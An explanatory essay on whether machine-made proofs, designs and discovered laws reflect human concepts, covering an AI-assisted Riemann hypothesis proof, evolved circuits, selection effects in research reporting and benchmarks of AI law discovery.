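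The new idea is in the first stage, and it adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated zero, just as (x − 3)⁵ has the zero x = 3 five times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts five times, there are at most 20 solutions.

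Repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step of imitating them with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows roughly as the square root of the upper limit of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

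This step looks like a translatable concept. Number theorists knew about theta lifts and Stepanov's method but had not combined them in this way. They can now state the combination in a couple of sentences, though they may not see why it works.

Other early readers also found familiar material in the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a very early look it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports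 that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and assigned each Lean file to a field by the names in it. He compared five proofs, two found with AI and three by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps covered 12 of the 35 fields, on a measure that counts fewer fields when the steps are unevenly spread, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that an automatic analysis of text and code produced the whole map.

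Zador concludes that the proof did not require a new kind of mathematics, at least based on what mathematicians know so far. That agrees with what number theorists have said, but the map could not have identified a new kind of mathematics. It places every file in one of 35 existing fields, so a new kind would have gone into whichever field had the most similar names. Unnecessary steps could also have made the proof look broader than it needed to be.

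Before the announcement, many people expected the problem to require new concepts. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao's view from March that it would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The proof seems to be an example of the second, as was an earlier AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI published in October. That hypothesis allows zeros off the line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists had worked through this proof within two weeks and found unexpected connections between old concepts but no new concepts.

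### Fifty-seven times shorter in five days

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists two editions, one of about 300,000 lines meant for reading and a compact one of about 76,000. The readable edition is some 57 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines came from poor organisation, and removing them took no deep concept. The readable edition is also four times as long as the compact one, because past a certain point a shorter proof is harder to read.

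Written explanations have followed, most of them also partly the work of AI. Rubinstein directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) mentions a later 45-page outline by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which lists the steps still taken on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of numbers, assuming that three published theorems hold. Since the method can be adapted to new problems, it is not a black box, although AI may have done some of the adapting.

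People still can't explain the whole proof. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also stops before the hardest arithmetic bound. Most of the parts that people can now explain resemble ordinary analysis, while the parts they can't explain are in the stage with the long chain of theta lifts. If the proof contains an unfamiliar concept that nobody has named, it is probably in that stage. But that stage also uses the most technical mathematics in the proof, so specialists would need longer to understand it even if it contained no such concept.

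### A proof that two specialists improved

In some cases people have already finished this work. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that settled two long-standing questions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Their proof simplified and strengthened one produced by an internal Anthropic model.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6 does, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. A simple method sorts the list, then for each number moves inwards from both ends to look for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places. The standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard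 too. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

The gain has no practical use. Even for a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is only about 1.017, a saving of less than 2% before counting any extra computation. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams must have understood the proof well to strengthen it, because that requires knowing which parts of an argument matter and which are wasteful. They are leading experts on these problems, however, and the proof was small enough for two people to rework. Their success doesn't show whether people could do the same with a proof spread over a dozen fields.

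### Must a proof give understanding?

Some philosophers think that a proof nobody understands is not fully a proof. In *After Math*, a response to OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, share and use again. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. In their view, such a proof answers the question but does not solve the problem.

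*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a later essay by De Toffoli and Duede, adds an argument about trust. Proofs are special because a reader can in principle check one without relying on anyone's word. Human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but people can find and repair the mistakes because they can understand the proofs. With 17 million lines of Lean, a reader has to rely on the checkers and on those who ran them.

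The argument about trust is the weaker one. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, which are much more reliable than human readers. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis also became public. It was written without AI, in ordinary mathematical language, and an expert had been reading it for months. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, working with AI agents, then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

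The argument about understanding is much stronger. De Toffoli and Duede point out that the institute offering a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem says it wants a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of computer-checked mathematics, said of the Riemann hypothesis after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But it seems odd to make understanding part of the definition of a proof, because Alpöge's argument, which was easier to follow on 30 November than on 20 November, would then have been gradually turning into a proof.

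Terence Tao also wants understanding, but he treats it as a later stage of the work. In his November post he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. One about the Navier–Stokes equations was technically readable but needed a professional write-up. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and he expected digesting it to take some time. McBurnett quotes a summer lecture in which Tao argued that mathematicians should give more credit for digestion, especially for giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof to take years.

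Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself has little practical value, and most of the benefit was supposed to come from the ideas people would develop while looking for it. Once the answer is known, fewer people may want to look for those ideas. Tao has also called AI's record at explaining mathematics mixed, because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the interesting ones.

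Both sides therefore agree that the Lean files alone are not enough. In practice, they differ in their predictions about whether the ideas can be extracted and whether anyone will make the effort. Evidence from the first weeks favours Tao on the easier parts of the Riemann proof, but the question is still open for the hardest part. The famous proofs are also more likely than most to be explained, because thousands of mathematicians want to understand them, while a machine-made proof of an obscure lemma may never be read.

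### A circuit that evolved on one chip

In mathematics the proof at least contains every step on which the result depends. Machine-made designs need not come with any reasons at all.

The classic example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in 1996. He wanted a chip that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used an evolutionary search instead of designing the circuit himself, and ran it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. A computer generated 50 random configurations of a 10-by-10 block of cells, loaded each one onto the real chip, played it both tones, and scored how much its output differed between them. It then copied the better configurations, mixed them and introduced random changes. After about 5,000 generations, the chip gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady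 low voltage for the other.

An engineer would normally use a clock to measure the length of each wave, but Thompson's chip had none. Its cells switched within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone took 100,000 billionths of a second to complete a cycle. When he held cells at a constant value one by one, he found that fewer than 40 of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip.

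In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell explained most of how the circuit worked. They found that its output was determined just after each pulse ended, and they worked out how loops of cells amplified a tiny physical effect into a steady output. They ruled out several possible sources of that effect, including heat from the circuit itself, but couldn't identify the actual source.

The unexplained part of the circuit is a physical property of one piece of silicon, not an idea about tones. The search that produced the circuit used no ideas about tones either. It kept the designs that scored well, and the score did not reward designs that would work on another chip or that an engineer could understand. In later experiments Thompson tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, which removes designs that depend on the quirks of one chip. The remaining designs should also be easier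 to explain, much as a greater variety of tasks narrowed the theories of the networks that learned mechanics.

### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

At the end of 2024 Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton and his colleagues described a system that designs parts of chips for high-frequency radio. Engineers usually choose a regular shape for the metal structures that guide the waves and adjust its dimensions. The new system divides the area into small squares and selects which to fill with metal. A grid of only 100 squares allows about 10³⁰ patterns, and simulating each one accurately is slow. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would scatter radio waves, and used its quick predictions to search for patterns that would behave much as they wanted. The system produces designs in minutes.

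The results look like random blotches and often perform better than conventional shapes. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, but also that human designers still have to correct some of the system's mistakes. Unlike Thompson's circuit, these designs involve no mysterious physics. Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electricity and magnetism, predict how every pattern behaves, and engineers chose the target behaviour and can measure it. But no one has a short explanation for why each square is where it is, and there may not be one. If millions of patterns meet the target, a search that doesn't select for tidiness will almost always return an untidy one. The designs are hard to follow more because a full explanation would be long than because the concepts are unfamiliar.

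Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used a program to search for better layouts for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light that has travelled along two arms several kilometres long. The program started with a very general arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other components, and adjusted their properties together to improve the simulated sensitivity. It could change the layout as well as the settings, because making a mirror reflect nothing in effect removes it. The team published 50 designs that were better in simulation than the best human plan for the next generation of detectors.

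Adhikari recalled that the early results looked alien, with no symmetry or sense of order. The team spent months cleaning them up and working out what the parts were for. One design had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in such an instrument. The clutter around this idea made the design look alien, but the idea was a human one that most physicists had overlooked. The researchers have explained only some of the 50 designs, and published the collection partly so that others could study the rest. The designs they understood first were probably those closest to known physics.

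### From the product back to its maker

Thompson's search and the search for detectors show most clearly why strange output is poor evidence of strange concepts. Both produced designs that baffled experts, yet neither contained a learned representation of its subject. Thompson's search selected among random changes, and the detector search repeatedly adjusted numbers in a simulator that used textbook physics. The radio system did include a trained network, but a slower search with an ordinary simulator could have found the same patterns, so the patterns are no evidence of what that network had learned.

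Familiar output is not much better evidence of familiar concepts. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, and Alpöge had it work in Lean, whose library is made up of definitions people chose. A proof in Lean will look like human mathematics for some of the same reasons that AM, working in Lisp, reached prime numbers. Alpöge also guided the search, and Quanta Magazine notes in *Transformation* that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person directing it. The proof's reliance on existing number theory is therefore only weak evidence that a system left to itself would arrive at the same concepts.

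A readable explanation can also describe a different argument from the one that works. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof published with it. The system produced both the checked proof and the readable one, and neither records how it found the result. Mathematicians' papers also seldom include the wrong turns and hunches that led to a theorem.

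Lean proofs have an advantage over designs and chess moves because they must spell out every definition they use. Grandmasters had to guess the idea behind a move in AlphaZero's games. A Lean proof can still contain an unfamiliar concept as an unnamed pattern, but the full pattern is there for anyone to find. Researchers could search the 17 million lines for arguments that recur many times and have no counterpart in Mathlib or the literature, name each one, and measure how much shorter the proof becomes. They could then ask for new proofs of related theorems and check whether the same patterns appear. A pattern that shortened several independent proofs would be a useful new concept, whether or not anything inside Claude corresponds to it. To find out whether anything does, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity while it works.

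## How selection shapes the record, and tests built to avoid it

Readers know about AlphaZero's chess concepts and the networks that learned to add because someone chose each problem, judged the result worth reporting and managed to describe it. Each step excludes some results. If these steps favour familiar concepts, the published record will be full of them even if most learners form different ones.

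### From the choice of problem to the printed feature

Researchers mostly test machines on problems with short answers that they already know, such as pendulums, planetary orbits and clock arithmetic. This lets them check a machine's answer, but it also limits most tests to cases where a short human description already works. Sometimes the method also contains part of the answer, as Hillar and Sommer showed for the program that recovered the energy of a pendulum.

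Fashion also affects the choice. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that the most visible AI work in physics has moved from programs that print equations to systems that only predict, such as GraphCast. They attribute the change to human incentives and practical choices. Because researchers have stopped asking for legible concepts, someone comparing older and newer work could wrongly conclude that machine concepts are becoming less legible.

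The criterion for success also affects which results enter the record. If the criterion is agreement with a textbook, a correct but unfamiliar description scores no better than a wrong one. The chess study also dropped any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. Shalyt and colleagues ask how anyone would recognise a major discovery that people can't interpret. They suggest measuring how much it compresses the data, which wouldn't depend on its being familiar to people.

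Researchers then choose which runs to report, and a program may have run many times with different settings or random starts before one run appears in a paper. They can also select among the results of a single run. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues gave 14 language models real data on 118 scientific problems and asked for a law for each. The models usually tried several formulas before submitting one. On the problems where one set of constants fits all the data, GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored on average 0.14 higher than the one it submitted, on a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5. A researcher who picked out the best formula and published it would make the model seem better at choosing among its formulas than it was.

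Finally, researchers describe the features they have labels for. In the larger protein model, for example, most features matched no concept on the researchers' list. If a paper prints twenty clearly labelled features, readers can't tell from these examples whether such features make up a tenth of the total or nine tenths.

### Filters that favour strange results

Other filters instead favor results that seem unfamiliar to people. AlphaGo's 37th move became famous because it looked inhuman, while its many ordinary moves drew little attention. Columbia announced "alternative physics" on the basis of two pendulum variables that nobody could identify.

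People may also call something alien when they just haven't examined it. Many of the card-shuffling networks that at first seemed unexplained turned out to have an irregular version of a known circuit. The same may be true of the unlabelled protein features, but they aren't evidence for either side until someone studies a random sample of them.

It would be convenient if the two kinds of filter cancelled out, but nobody has measured how strong either one is.

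### How much one success is worth

Suppose a recognisable law emerges in 80% of attempts if machines converge on human concepts, and in 20% if they don't. A laboratory promises to publish whatever happens, makes one attempt and gets a recognisable law. This result is four times as likely if machines converge, so a reader who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of convergence at 80%.

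Now suppose the laboratory makes twenty attempts and publishes if any of them succeeds. The ratio becomes

(1 − 0.2²⁰) / (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 1.000 / 0.988 ≈ 1.01

An undecided reader should move only from 50% to about 50.3%, even if the paper is the same as before, because a paper of this kind was almost certain to appear either way.

If the laboratory reported all twenty attempts, each success would multiply the ratio by 4 and each failure would divide it by 4. Twelve successes and eight failures would favour convergence by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. One success and nineteen failures would count against it by 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion to 1. So a single reported success, which looks like mild support for convergence, could come from a set of results that is overwhelming evidence against it.

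These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Twenty copies of one network trained on the same data are closer to a single attempt, so the real ratios would be much less extreme. The calculation also applies to strange results. If the laboratory published only when one of its twenty attempts produced an unrecognisable law, the paper would be evidence for divergence by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1.

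Real systems look better with more attempts, though sometimes by less than the simple calculation implies. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues asked language models to find the laws of simulated worlds. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on one attempt and 50% within five. If every attempt at every world had an independent 26% chance of success, the model would be expected to pass 78% within five. The actual figure was lower because the model kept failing on the same worlds.

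### Models that have read the answers

Language models have their own selection effect, the most direct form of the shared-data problem. Their training text includes physics textbooks, so a model that outputs a known law may be repeating what it was trained on.

*The Feynman Lectures on Physics* supplied the standard test equations for this field. *LLM-SR* (2024) found that a language model, given a description of each problem, assigned much higher probability to the Feynman equations than to newly written ones. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tracked a model's error as it revised its formulas. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply within the first few tries, which suggests that the model was remembering the answers rather than searching for them.

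To make recitation harder, Shojaee and colleagues wrote 239 new problems. In 111 of them, they rearranged a Feynman equation so that one of its inputs became the output. For example, the formula for how an object's mass grows with its speed,

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

would become

v = c √(1 − m₀²/m²)

They kept the new equations within the old ones' range of complexity and dropped any that a language model could produce without seeing data. The other 128 problems add an invented term to a familiar equation. For example, a chemical reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration and k and β are constants.

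The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented terms, the best scores ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. Systems did worse on rearranged equations than on original ones of the same complexity, so complexity can't explain the difference. Memory is the most likely explanation, but rearranging an equation doesn't entirely prevent systems from relying on memory. *A-SR* (2026) points out that rearranged equations still contain recognisable pieces and that the problem descriptions give hints.

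The models in that test were also weak by current standards. Huang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and measured memory directly by giving each model only a description of the variables and asking for the published formula. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the 118 problems, some but not all recalled it for 61, and none did for 46.

They then built a simulator for each problem. Its hidden law was the published formula with a change to its structure. In an earthquake problem, they added a term for how shaking weakens with distance. The models chose their own measurements and tried to work out the law.

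| Who recalled the published formula | Models recovered the published part | Models recovered the whole altered law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 models | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model | 61% | 12–13% |

All 14 models recovered the published part of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, but none recovered the new part. Memory evidently helps models find the familiar part of a law, but it made almost no difference to whether they found the new part.

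The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 recovered the whole altered law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall, a result that recitation can't explain. But AI agents had proposed the changes to the laws, and a judge had selected them partly for physical plausibility, so even the new terms were probably of a familiar kind.

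The NewtonBench benchmark makes simpler changes to known laws, such as making gravity weaken with r^1.5 instead of r². *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on it with a method that records each hypothesis and the evidence against it. The models recovered 91–94% of the easiest laws in isolation, but only 11–18% of the hardest laws when these were part of a complex system.

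Many of the failures seem to have little to do with concepts. Yu and colleagues examined 243 runs of one model without their method. In 25% of the runs it made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16% it kept a belief after recognising evidence against it. A system that misreads its data may miss a human law without having found a different one.

### Text that stops before the discovery

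A model can't recite a discovery if all its training text is older. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The model talkie has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from English text written before 1931. Its developers suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computation, but they don't report that it has. They did test it on programming, which didn't exist in 1930. After seeing a few examples in the language Python, talkie wrote some correct programs, all of them either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and it changed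 a plus sign to a minus to write the function that shifts each letter back. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but it is a long way from arriving at a new scientific concept.

The model also contains information from after the period its training text was meant to cover, including about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Later facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues found that modern text-recognition software sometimes inserted modern facts when it transcribed old pages. They also used present-day Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations, and they acknowledge that this inevitably affected its behaviour.

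Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. When they trained it to follow instructions, they used answers that contained only words from an old source document and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". To check whether later knowledge had leaked in, they measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 dated events. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well than those of earlier events, whereas a modern model showed little difference.

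Luo and colleagues still describe a complete clean-up as difficult, and other models show why. A model that Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained in 2025 on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". GPT-1900 is meant to contain only nineteenth-century knowledge. It comes in two versions because, as its developer, mhla, writes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard one "includes some post-1900 data".

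These models are also weak at science. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo's model scored 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Some of the questions may concern things nobody knew in 1913, but the models would be poor physicists even by the standards of their time. If one of them failed to discover general relativity, that would be almost no evidence about whether relativity is a natural concept. A failure would be stronger evidence if the same kind of model, trained on still older text, had already made several easier discoveries.

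A success would need careful checking too. The person who writes the prompt knows the answer, and could give away part of Einstein's reasoning by drawing attention to the similarity between gravity and acceleration. The researchers would have to use a neutral prompt, report how many times they tried, and show that the model knew no other physics from after its cut-off date. Even then, the model would have learned its starting concepts from people, so its success would show that human physics in 1911 leads naturally to human physics in 1915, which is only part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis claims.

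To be evidence that machines arrive at different concepts, the model would have to explain the same observations equally well in different terms. By 1911 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. If a model accounted for this and the bending of starlight as accurately as general relativity does, but without anything like curved space and time, it would be striking evidence that there is more than one way to explain them.

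### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can also invent the laws themselves. The 22 worlds in DiscoverPhysics include forces that fade unusually fast with distance, hidden particles, and extra dimensions. A language model places test particles, receives noisy measurements of their paths and chooses further experiments. It then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion. It passes if the predictions have an error below 10% and another language model, using a marking scheme that people wrote, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

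Wiemann and colleagues gave eleven models five attempts at each world and included every attempt in the results, so nobody could select the best ones. They also kept half the worlds private, which should stop future models from learning the answers.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations and passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's constants without changing its picture of the world. Even the best models usually failed when a world contained something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. Yu and colleagues improved results by giving models better habits of investigation. With their method, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 36% of the worlds they tested within three attempts, compared with 18% without it.

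The marking scheme still favours human concepts. If a system predicted a world perfectly but described it in terms its designers hadn't thought of, it would fail. Systems that make excellent predictions but get poor marks for explanation are therefore a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, although most will probably have found only flexible formulas that happen to fit.

DiscoverPhysics also tells the model that there is a law to find and that it may be unusual. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out these hints in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 language models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, gave them no task, and let them push things around and build tools. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered law. In one, a constant force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly switched the force off.

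GPT-6-Astra stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, the figure rose to 28.6%. In the room with the red ball, the ball started moving unexpectedly, and GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned experiment to find out why. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan after a similar event. Deciding what needs explaining is evidently a large part of discovery, and in most tests the designers have already decided it for the machine.

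The scoring criterion greatly affected the results. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. If Yang and colleagues had scored only the final answer, Claude Opus 5 would have come close to GPT-6-Astra's 19.0%.

One room had ordinary physics. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room because they claimed an altered law that didn't exist or explained ordinary behaviour without good evidence. One model attributed a ball's longer roll on a grey tile to low friction, but the ball was already moving before the push.

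### A test that either side could lose

Success in these invented worlds shows that language models can extend human concepts to new laws, but not that a learner without those concepts would form them. To test that, researchers would need to train networks of several designs, none of which have seen human text, on raw observations of an invented world. The world should allow more than one accurate description, since otherwise any good predictor would have to use the same one. People who don't know the law should study the same world, so that researchers can compare the networks with what people work out as well as with the designer's answer.

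The researchers would publish the number of runs and the criterion for a match before they started, and report every run afterwards. Convergence on human concepts would gain strong support if most of the networks formed the same variables as the people, and altering those variables inside a network changed its predictions as expected. It would lose support if the networks predicted just as well with other variables. If the networks also agreed with each other on these other variables, and trained people still couldn't state them briefly after a reasonable amount of study, that would be the best evidence so far of an alien concept. Networks that predicted badly would not be evidence for either side.

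A few of the worlds should have no short law. Any recognisable law that researchers found in a network trained on one of these would be a false alarm, and the number of false alarms would show how easily people find a familiar concept that isn't there.
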